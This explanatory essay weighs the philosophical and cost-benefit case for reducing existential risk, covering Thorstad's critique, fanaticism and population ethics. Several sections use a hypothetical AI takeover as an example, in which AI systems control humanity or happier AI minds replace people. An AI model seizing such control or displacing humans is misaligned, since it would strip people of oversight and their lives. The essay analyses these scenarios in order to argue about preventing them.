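- If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, the cut is worth 0.5v.
- If it grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth 4.5v.
- If it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the cut is worth 60.5v. But the expansion would have to begin almost at once.
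- If the value stays constant but the action cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century as well, it is worth about 0.56v.

Neither Thorstad nor Greaves and MacAskill apply the simple model to the AI example. With 10¹⁰ lives and a constant risk of 20 percent each century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives (10¹⁰ divided by 0.2) instead of 100 trillion. If $100 reduces the risk by 1 in a trillion, it saves about 0.05 lives in expectation.

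That is 2,000 times less than before, though still twice as good as bednets. About 0.01 of the 0.05 comes from the next hundred years and 0.04 from everything afterwards. On these numbers, funding AI safety would still be sensible, but strong longtermism would be hard to defend, because it requires the far-future benefits to be many times larger than the best near-future ones.

Someone who thinks the total risk is 20 percent probably puts AI's share higher than 0.1 percent. If she puts it at 10 percent and still thinks a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of it, each $100 saves about 5 lives, or 200 times as many as if it were spent on bednets. A fifth of that benefit would come within a century. So for someone this pessimistic about AI, AI safety can be a very good use of money even if the future is short, but the case for it then depends much less on the far future.

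Valuing benefits more just because they come earlier would also shrink the result. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, all future lives together would count for about as much as one century's worth does now, and the estimate in the AI example would fall to 0.01 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest preference for earlier benefits would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject this preference, since it is hard to see why a person's pain should matter less because it comes later.

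### Will the danger pass?

Many pessimists can reply to Thorstad that the risk won't stay high. They think humanity has recently become able to destroy itself, hasn't yet learned to manage this power, and will be fairly safe once it learns to. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of Sagan's, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

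Suppose the risk is r in this century and a much lower q in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, and cutting its risk by a fraction f is worth

frv/q.

With r at 20 percent, f at 10 percent and q at 0.01 percent, the gain is 200v. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, the gain would be 0.1v, so the same action is 2,000 times as valuable if the danger is about to pass.

This is a demanding assumption. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes together at about 0.01 percent a century, so for the total to fall that low, people would have to eliminate nearly all the risk they create themselves. They would also have to do it soon. Thorstad calculates how the value of the same 10 percent cut shrinks as the dangerous period gets longer. (The column for one century follows from the formula above.)

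| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should do a lot to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

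Pessimists believe the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. As Thorstad says, future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to suggest that the risk will rise. He considers three arguments that it will fall instead.

**Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks civilization as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk by so much. For example, a country with 5 percent of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens already has a twentieth as much reason to prevent extinction as a united world would. Uniting the world would therefore make prevention at most twenty times more important to that country, but the risk needs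 to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20 percent to 0.01 percent.

In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled an economy that divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety. Consumption raises the risk of extinction and safety work lowers it. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move resources into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

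Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, the dangers that most worry pessimists come more from new technology than from consumption, and safety research can itself be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Second, the model describes what a society should do, but in reality each country would rather let the others pay for protection. A comment under *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most of the result comes from assuming that safety research lowers risk exponentially and fast, which would mean that the model assumes much of what it is supposed to show.

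**Space.** Settling other planets would help greatly against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that these are a tiny part of the total risk. It should also help against nuclear war, since the soot would stay on Earth. It would help much less against AI, because a system able to take over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars. Distance might protect people in other star systems, but no one will live there for many millennia, and by then the last column of the table applies.

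Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, that AI itself will end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. It is probably the most important of the four for pessimists, since AI could change the world within decades. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent human-made catastrophes by detecting a new pathogen within hours, inventing defences as fast as others invent weapons, and helping governments keep agreements they can't enforce now. Bostrom has suggested that it could also put the world under a single authority able to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe.

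There are at least three difficulties with this. If rival states each had an AI that did what they wanted, their arms race might speed up. AI could also invent new weapons, and might squeeze several centuries of dangerous discoveries into a few decades. And an authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also entrench a tyranny.

For the 10 percent cut to be worth anything like 200v, AI would also have to remove most of the other risks, as well as stop being dangerous itself. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves about 7 percent. If that risk continued in every later century, humanity would survive for only about 15 centuries on average, and the cut would be worth 0.3v. If AI did remove most of the other risks, preventing extinction by nuclear war in the meantime would be almost as valuable as preventing an AI takeover, because whoever survived the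 war would still have a good chance of reaching the safe period.

None of these arguments justifies confidence that the danger will pass, but the case for reducing risk doesn't require it. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent per century for ever, and a 1 percent chance that it falls to 0.01 percent per century after this one. The 10 percent cut is then worth about 2.1v, over twenty times as much as in the simple model. The AI example then gives about 1 life per $100, forty times as many as bednets. If the chance that the danger passes is 1 in 1,000, the example still gives 0.15 lives per $100.

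*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about uncertainty over a constant risk. The economist Nicholas Stern put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. If Stern is right, humanity will last about 1,000 years on average, and if the risk is a tenth of his figure, it will last about 10,000. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect about 5,500 years. Averaging the two risks first would wrongly give her only about 1,800. The reply also points out that Thorstad's model treats every catastrophe as extinction, which a nuclear war probably wouldn't be.

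So Thorstad's objection is decisive only against people who are almost certain that the risk will stay high. But it still changes what the argument rests on, because a pessimist who gives the time of perils only a 1 percent chance gets nearly all of her 2.1v from that possibility.

### Should tiny chances of vast benefits decide everything?

Most people would take a 1 percent chance seriously, but the same reasoning applies to much smaller chances. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a 1 in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that such a gamble is always better once the prize is large enough, however small the chance. Greaves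 and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their case could fail.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a long series of bets. In a version with numbers, the first option saves a thousand people for certain. At each step, the chance of winning falls by 1% of its current value and the prize becomes a thousand times larger. Each new bet looks better than the one before, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is only 1 in a trillion. Anyone who would rather save the original thousand must at some step turn down a prize a thousand times larger because the chance of winning it is 1% lower.

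The case for reducing existential risk relies on fanaticism to a degree that depends on who is spending and how large a future they assume. In the AI example, a society that spends a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People take precautions against much smaller chances. A cyclist has roughly a 1 in a million chance of being killed on a 35-mile ride, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet. An individual who gives $10,000 to the same cause as the society has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill admit that it is hard to find everyday decisions that depend on such small probabilities, but they suspect that our intuitions about them are unreliable.

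Fanaticism becomes a serious problem at the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives at stake. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* points out that, at this estimate, spending $100 to reduce the risk does more good than spending it on bednets if it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. By that standard, it would be worth spending the entire yearly output of the United States to reduce existential risk by half a trillionth of a percent. Nearly any project said to benefit the future might meet this standard, and nobody could tell whether it does.

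One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose a society ignores any chance below 1 in a million that its spending will prevent a catastrophe. The AI example would still count, but the pandemic example would not, because $250 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 2 million. The asteroid search would fall much further below the threshold.

The same rule has an odd result when applied to individuals. If 100,000 people could each give $10,000 to AI safety, each of them could ignore the cause under the rule, even though a society deciding whether to spend the same billion dollars would have to take it seriously. The result also depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. The chance that a house catches fire in any particular minute is negligible, but the chance over many years is high enough to justify a smoke alarm.

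A more careful version excludes only the most improbable outcomes and still counts small contributions. A 10 percent chance of an AI takeover would count, and so would a donation that reduced it very slightly. But the 1 in a billion chance of settling the Solar System would be excluded, so the low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives would lose that support. The restricted estimate would still hold for someone who expects humanity to last a million years. For someone who bases it on a 0.1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, it would depend on how small a probability she is willing to ignore.

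The other remedy is to set a limit on how valuable the future can be. Suppose each life adds value until there have been a trillion more people, after which further lives add nothing. All three estimates are above this limit, so they give the same answer, and whether people settle the galaxy no longer affects it. The AI example comes to 1 life per $100. It would still be more cost-effective than bednets with any limit above 25 billion lives, or two and a half centuries at ten billion people a century.

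But a limit also has a strange effect on the value of bednets. If humanity will pass the limit anyway, saving a child from malaria today adds nothing to the total. A donor would therefore have to know how many people will live in the far future before she could say whether the child's life was worth saving.

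## Why would it be bad if future people never existed?

If a nuclear war killed everyone, the people alive at the time would lose the rest of their lives, but the trillions who might have come later would lose nothing, because they would never exist. The philosopher Walter Glannon, quoted in BioEdge (2025), writes that after our extinction the world will be "good or bad for no one".

If this showed that extinction isn't bad, similar reasoning would show that death isn't bad either. A woman who dies at twenty isn't around to miss the next sixty years, yet most people think her death harms her, because she would otherwise have had a longer and better life. But we can compare the two lives she might have had, whereas someone who never exists has no life to compare. This is Schell's problem of the missing victim. Whether the absence of future people is bad is a question in population ethics,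 the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

We also need to know what to compare extinction with. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that we should compare extinction by nuclear war with a future in which the war never happens, rather than one in which a slightly less deadly war leaves a few survivors on a ruined planet. Extinction may seem hardly worse than that second future. He draws on Jeff McMahan's work on death. When a bus kills a pedestrian, we measure her loss against a life in which the bus never hit her, rather than one in which it left her with injuries that killed her a few weeks later. An abridged version of Mogensen's section on population ethics appears as "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?" in the 2025 collection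 edited by Greaves and colleagues.

### Who is worse off in a bad future?

Even when many people will exist in the future, it can be hard to identify anyone whom a choice harms. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a community that must either conserve its natural resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries, and then much worse for many centuries, though their lives will still be worth living.

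The choice between depletion and conservation also changes who is born, as a traffic jam does. After two centuries, no one alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Someone born into the depleted world can't complain that conservation would have been better for her, because under conservation she would never have been born. Depletion also benefits the people alive when the community makes the choice. The non-identity problem is that most people still think depletion is the wrong choice, even though it is hard to name anyone it harms.

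Decisions about war and AI raise the same problem, since closing missile bases or delaying new AI systems would also change who is born. Suppose that AI systems take over and leave people with poor, closely guarded lives that are still barely worth living. A woman born into that world in 2300 owes her existence to the takeover, much as the descendants of a war's survivors would owe theirs to the war.

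On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. There are two versions of this view:

- A narrow version compares each person only with herself. The takeover isn't worse for the woman born in 2300, so her poor life doesn't count against it.
- A wide version compares the people who would live in one future with the different people who would live in the other. If the same number live either way, the future in which they are worse off is worse.

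Parfit thought it makes no moral difference if our choice changes which people will exist, and the wide version implies the same in the depletion case. But extinction leaves no later people, and neither version explains what is bad about that.

### Does an extra happy life make the world better?

On the total view, every life worth living makes the world better, however many people there already are. This gives a simple explanation of why extinction would be bad and avoids the non-identity problem, because it doesn't matter who the people are. The view's main problem is the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion units. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have twice that, so on the total view their world is better, even though their lives are barely worth living.

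Mogensen thinks this could affect the value of human survival. Populations of wild vertebrates on land have fallen by an average of 28 percent in forty years, largely because of people. If most wild animals have lives barely worth living, a human future would contain far fewer but better lives than a future left to the animals. On the total view, the animals' future might be better. Mogensen doesn't claim that it would be. Nobody has worked out the totals, and people may be the only species that could protect life on Earth when the Sun grows too hot in about a billion years.

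One way to keep the total view but avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to rank kinds of wellbeing like Olympic medals, where a country with one more gold finishes higher however many silvers another country has. If friendship and understanding are gold and mild comfort is silver, no number of comfortable but empty lives can outweigh one very good human life. But then the smallest gain in friendship or understanding would justify any loss of mild comfort, which also seems wrong. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some other plausible principle.

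On a second view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing, rather than the highest total. This also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and it fits the idea that a good society is one where people live well, however many there are. But if ten billion people with a wellbeing of 70 join ten billion at 80, the average falls to 75, so the view implies that adding people who are glad to be alive makes the world worse. It also implies that a world with one person at 81 is better than a world with eight billion at 80. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, suggests that almost everyone would reject that conclusion.

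The average view can even imply that it is good to create miserable people, as long as everyone else is more miserable. Most philosophers think this is a decisive objection. Mogensen and several colleagues found that other people are less sure. When asked about particular populations, people tended to think that adding miserable lives was good if it raised the average, but they leaned the other way when asked about the same idea in general terms, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

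A third view sets a critical level of wellbeing above zero, and a new life makes the world better only if it exceeds that level. If the critical level is 10, a person at 50 adds 40 and a person at 1 subtracts 9, so a vast population at 1 is very bad. The drawback is that creating people who are glad to be alive can make the world worse, and can even be worse than creating people in agony. A thousand people at 5 would subtract 5,000, while ten people in agony at minus 100 would subtract only 1,100.

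The critical level also matters a great deal for digital minds. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work. Many of the copies would exist for only a few minutes or hours, long enough to finish one task. Trillions of short, pleasant lives could add up to a wonderful future on the total view, but the same future would be a catastrophe on a critical-level view, because each life is probably too short to reach the level.

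### The case for neutrality

Many people reject all three views because they don't think an extra happy life makes the world better or worse. In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that making existing people happy is morally good, but creating new happy people is morally neutral. A couple do nothing wrong if they decide against having a child who would be happy, and few people think they need an excuse.

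The philosopher Johann Frick explains this by comparing wellbeing to promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so you can keep them. In the same way, if a child will exist, you have a reason to make her life go well, but this isn't a reason to have her.

But a couple who know that their child would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for the view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better.

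The table below applies each view to an example in which 100 billion more people will live, each with a wellbeing of 50, if humanity survives and runs its own affairs. For the average view, we also assume that 100 billion people have already lived, with an average wellbeing of 20. The figures compare each outcome with survival and leave out the harm to people alive at the time. They are in billions of units, except in the row for the average view. Both person-affecting views include the asymmetry. The last column assumes that AI minds can be moral patients.

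| View | Nuclear extinction | AI control, lives at 5 | AI control, lives at −5 | AI minds at 80 replace us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −5,000 | −4,500 | −5,500 | +3,000 |
| Critical level of 10 | −4,000 | −4,500 | −5,500 | +3,000 |
| Average | −15 | −22.5 | −27.5 | +15 |
| Narrow person-affecting | neutral | neutral | −500 | neutral |
| Wide person-affecting | neutral | −4,500 | −5,500 | +3,000 |

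On a person-affecting view, nuclear extinction involves no long-term loss, only the deaths of the people alive at the time. The view has much less effect on the case against a lasting bad future. If people under AI control have lives worse than nothing, that future is bad on every view in the table. If their lives are poor but still worth living, it is bad on the wide person-affecting view but not on the narrow one.

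The last column shows an uncomfortable implication of the total view. If eight billion people were killed and each lost 25 units, the total loss would be 200 billion units, far less than the 3,000 billion gained when happier AI minds take their place. Someone who accepts these numbers can still think it would be wrong to kill everyone for that gain, but not because the outcome would be worse.

### Does the case for longtermism survive?

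Greaves and MacAskill accept that it is controversial whether adding happy lives is good, but argue that the case for acting on the far future can rest instead on making future people better off, since many will exist anyway (Southan 2022, *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*). On this argument, an AI takeover that leaves people alive is the obvious danger to prevent.

This works quite well on the wide version. In their cautious AI example, $100 saves 100 lives, if we count every future life that an AI catastrophe would prevent. Suppose only a tenth of these catastrophes would leave a full-sized population living under AI control, and each person would lose half of what makes life good. Spending $100 on preventing them would still do as much good as saving 5 lives, which is 200 times as many as bednets save for the same money. But on the narrow version, only futures in which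 people are miserable count, and these are probably a small share.

The reply adds little to the case for preventing nuclear war. A war might make the future bad for a long time by destroying farmland or bringing a brutal government to power, but most of the long-term loss that Parfit and Sagan had in mind was people who would never be born. So a longtermist who gives up the total view for a person-affecting one has a reason to move money from preventing nuclear war to preventing bad futures under AI, even if she thinks a war is more likely.

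### Can neutrality stay neutral?

The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks neutrality undermines longtermism. In his 2022 review of a book by MacAskill, he wrote that if extra lives don't make the world better, small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else. He also thought that, of Parfit's three outcomes, many people would see a greater gap between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people than between that war and extinction.

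In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, a handout for a talk in Stockholm, Steele (2022) argues that neutrality is much stranger than this. Her chapter "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", in the 2025 collection, is on the same subject. She builds on the philosopher John Broome's work on what "neutral" could mean here.

If adding a person is neutral, the world with that person and the world without them must not be fully comparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Suppose Anna could live alone or with Ben, whose wellbeing would be either 5 or 6. If adding Ben at either level left the world exactly as good as before, the two worlds with Ben would be equally good. But they can't be, because the world where his wellbeing is 6 is better for him and no worse for Anna.

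This has surprising results once other things change too. Steele uses four outcomes, which she takes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (the names are added here):

| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

E is the same as D except that Clara exists, so by neutrality D isn't better than E. F is better than E, because the same people exist and have more wellbeing in total, more equally shared. If D were better than F, it would also be better than E, which it isn't. So D isn't better than F. But moving from D to F makes Ben worse off and otherwise only adds a happy Clara, so her existence somehow makes up for his loss.

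Neutrality can cancel gains in the same way. F differs from G only by adding Clara, so F isn't better than G. Since F is better than E, E can't be better than G either. Yet moving from G to E gives Ben more, takes nothing from Anna, and adds a person who is glad to be alive. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel both good and bad changes. He thought it would force us to conclude that global warming is probably neutral rather than bad, since it will change how many people are born.

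Steele applies this to Parfit's outcomes. If happy lives are neutral, extinction probably isn't worse than the war that kills 99 percent, as Setiya wanted. But it isn't worse than peace either. This follows from comparing both with a future that has exactly as many people as peace would. In that future, the people alive now die as early as they would in the extinction case, but later people are so happy that total wellbeing is higher than after peace. Compared with extinction, this future only adds happy lives, so it isn't better than extinction. But it is better than peace, so peace can't be better than extinction.

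Almost nobody believes this, even among people who are neutral about having children. Steele finds it perhaps the most disturbing implication of neutrality. It depends on the assumptions that, of two outcomes with the same number of people, the one with more total wellbeing is better, and that adding even the happiest life makes the world neither better nor worse. Someone could drop the second assumption and hold that adding lives above some level makes the world better. But that would bring back much of the longtermist argument, since future people might well live above that level.

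Neutrality also doesn't protect people alive now from having to make sacrifices, and that protection was much of its appeal. If Clara's existence can make up for Ben's loss, the existence of enough future people can make up for large losses to everyone alive today, in the sense that the result is no worse. Steele concludes that some version of neutrality may still be defensible, but that the dispute should be about whether people ever face choices with such enormous effects on the future. She compares this to the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would save a child from drowning in a pond should also give to the world's poorest people. In both cases, she thinks the new claim is that our ordinary choices have such high stakes.

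### Should we want humanity to end?

The asymmetry seems to imply that it would be best if no one had children and humanity died out. Among billions of future people, some will have lives worse than nothing. Under the asymmetry, their misery counts against creating them, but the happiness of everyone else doesn't count in favor of creating those people.

Mogensen thinks this argument assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject. Suppose Anna again has a wellbeing of 5. If Ben and Clara join her at 1 each, neutrality implies that the result is no worse than Anna existing alone. Suppose instead that Ben is at minus 1 and Clara is at 5. This is better than both being at 1, because Clara gains more than Ben loses. So it can't be worse than Anna existing alone either, even though Ben's life is not worth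 living.

He uses a similar argument against David Benatar, the South African philosopher who thinks coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure without any pain would be no worse than never existing. But most people would prefer a life of great joy with a little pain. If the joyful life is better than the mildly pleasant one, it can't be worse than never existing.

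The argument shows only that the asymmetry doesn't make extinction better. Neutrality can cancel gains as easily as losses, so we may also be unable to say that extinction is worse, even if every future life would be happy.

There is a more serious argument for extinction, which Mogensen himself set out in *The weight of suffering* (2022). It uses two principles that many people find plausible:

1. Some torment is so terrible that it is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly worse than nothing.
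2. However many happy people we add to the world, adding enough lives that are slightly worse than nothing as well will make the overall change bad.

By the second principle, for any number of happy lives, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. By the first, a population in terrible torment is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy lives too. No amount of happiness can then make up for the torment. If the human future will contain suffering like that, as it probably will if it is long, we seem to have a reason to prefer no future at all.

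One way to avoid this problem is to reject the second principle. On the view that ranks wellbeing like medals, very good human lives can outweigh any number of lives that are slightly worse than nothing. Mogensen suggests that this might apply to American broiler chickens, of which farmers raised almost 9 billion in 2007. Many people think a broiler's life is worse than nothing, but people disagree about how much worse.

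Some philosophers accept that no happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that this needn't make extinction desirable all things considered, because the view covers only part of what makes outcomes good or bad, and it can matter how humanity ends. Another essay from the center describes a world where everyone strongly prefers not to have children and nobody is worse off for it. If nothing has gone wrong when that population dies out, perhaps we fear extinction mostly because of the violence and the broken plans. Simon Knutsson thinks it is acceptable to argue that people should stop having children, but rules out violence.

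Nuclear war would be a terrible way to reduce suffering, because it would cause an enormous amount and probably leave survivors and wild animals who could still suffer. An AI takeover might be even worse if the AI systems created minds that suffered. So even someone who would welcome a peaceful end to humanity has strong reasons to prevent both.

The people who put most weight on suffering may therefore disagree with other longtermists more about what to do after the danger has passed than about AI. Mogensen has made some of the strongest arguments for their side, but he still concluded, in an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

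### What if we can't decide between these views?

All of the views have serious problems, so it would be unreasonable to be certain of any of them. Some philosophers handle this uncertainty as they handle other kinds, by weighting what each view implies by how likely the view is to be right. Suppose someone thinks the total view has a 10 percent chance of being right, and gives future happy lives no value if it is wrong. In the cautious AI example, $100 would then be worth 10 lives instead of 100, which is still 400 times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets.

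If she also expects a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, the number of future lives that $100 saves falls from 0.04 to 0.004. Adding the benefits within the next hundred years brings the total to about 0.014, which is less than the 0.025 from bednets. So moral uncertainty helps the longtermist's case a lot if the future is likely to be long, but very little otherwise.

It is also hard to compare how much is at stake on different views. On the average view, adding one person at welfare level 50 to nine people at 40 raises the average by 1, but adding her to ten billion people at 40 raises it by only about a billionth. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 10, she adds 40 in both cases. Greaves and Ord argued in 2017 that when populations are very large, views like the critical-level view will therefore usually determine what we should do, even if we think they are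 much less likely to be right.

This depends on using the same exchange rate between the views in every decision. Some philosophers, including MacAskill and Ord, have proposed adjusting the rate for each decision so that equally plausible views get equal weight. Mogensen points out that, with this adjustment, the critical-level view can't swamp the average view in a choice between two options. Nobody has shown which method is right. Assigning zero to neutral lives in the calculation above is also a simplification, because neutral doesn't mean equally good.

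Moral uncertainty can also count against humanity's survival. Someone evenly divided between the total view and a critical level of 10 should act roughly as if the critical level were 5, so lives with welfare between 0 and 5 count as losses. Mogensen makes a similar point about equality. Hardly anyone thinks inequality is good in itself, but many people think it is bad. Every new generation adds new cases of inequality, and if each case might make the world a little worse, we have a slight reason to want fewer generations.

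### What would be lost besides happy lives?

Some people want humanity to continue for reasons that have nothing to do with how many happy lives there will be. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who denied that we have any duty to add happy people, still hoped that what he saw as a great human adventure would go on. Mathematics is unfinished, and so are the attempts to end poverty and to understand the brain. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave libraries standing with nobody able to read the books. (Why this should matter to people alive now, who have put work into such projects, is the subject of the next section.)

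Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unusual ability to think, feel and act morally, and that valuing something properly includes wanting it to last. This explains why people can care about humanity's survival without wanting as many people as possible. A person who loves elephants wants there to be elephants in a thousand years, but doesn't mind whether there are half a million or a million.

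It also explains why many people would object to being replaced by happier AI minds. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. A museum shouldn't burn a Rembrandt in exchange for two slightly finer paintings. But if the new minds were copies of human brains, with human memories and ways of thinking, they might count as a continuation of humanity. Humanity would also still exist under AI control, so this argument counts against a takeover only if AI control prevents people from using the abilities that make humanity valuable.

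Mogensen has several doubts about Frick's argument. First, Frick meant it to be compatible with neutrality about happy lives, which can cancel the value of humanity's survival just as it cancelled Ben's gain. Second, humanity may not deserve to be preserved. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. People have also driven many other species to extinction, and anyone who thinks existing valuable things should last ought to regret that as well. This second doubt seems weaker, since we don't usually think that a country's crimes, however terrible, are a reason to let its people die out.

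Another reason is that future people could add to humanity's achievements in knowledge and art. Parfit expected the highest achievements to lie in the future, but it isn't clear that more achievements are always better. Francis Ford Coppola made the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* between 1972 and 1979, and Mogensen suggests that his career might have been a greater achievement if he had then retired to make wine. If we judge humanity's achievements by their average level, a long, comfortable decline could make its history worse. That might be a reason not to want humanity to last as long as possible, but it is hardly a reason to let humanity end this century, when so much of science is recent.

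None of these reasons gets much stronger as the possible future gets larger. If humanity is valuable in the way a species or a great painting is, losing it would be terrible whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ people were still to come. The argument therefore doesn't depend on resolving disputes about space settlement and tiny probabilities, but nobody can use it to turn the loss into a number of lives and compare it with the lives bednets save. Anyone relying on these reasons must judge directly how much humanity's survival is worth, and can't assume that it outweighs everything else.

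## Is there a case that rests only on people alive now?

A nuclear war or a misaligned AI could kill most of the people alive today, and a government can want to prevent that without having any view about future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the 2025 Oxford collection, Shulman and Thornley apply the method American agencies already use to decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. They conclude that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if only living Americans count.

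For AI, considering only people alive now can instead be a reason to accept risk. Most of them will die within a few decades unless medicine changes completely. If superintelligence could bring about that change, people who care only about the living might want it soon, even at a high risk of catastrophe.

### The cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their main probabilities for the next hundred years from Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. An average American then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

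They price this risk using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, and that amount is the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

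The measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend include prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and research on AI safety. They expect all of this to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Their cautious estimate of the benefit goes as follows:

1. The measures lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the coming decade by 0.1 percentage points.
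2. Each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit comes at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. At that reduction, with the $11.8 million value and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

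The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. They support it only by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious assumptions, the spending fails the cost-benefit test if the measures lower the risk by less than about 1 in 1,600. But most of the money is for pandemics. They allow at most about $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI, and at that price either set of measures pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is 0.3 percent of the nuclear risk or 0.15 percent of the AI risk.

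Shulman and Thornley may overstate these risks. Ord's figure for AI includes takeovers that leave most people alive, and a nuclear war would kill five billion people only if the amount of soot were close to the worst case in the famine studies. But even if both risks were a tenth as large, the money would need to remove only 3 percent of one and 1.5 percent of the other. The case for this part of the spending is therefore fairly strong, provided the measures don't backfire. Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures.

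In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones arrives at a much larger sum for AI alone. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Jones says, the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. For the United States that is around $300 billion a year, and nobody knows whether AI safety research could use that much money well.

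### What longtermism would still add

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government following this method would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one following a strong longtermist policy, which would treat the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. One reason is that the best measures against existential risk, such as AI safety research, are also cheap ways to save the lives of people alive now, so a government following this method would already fund them.

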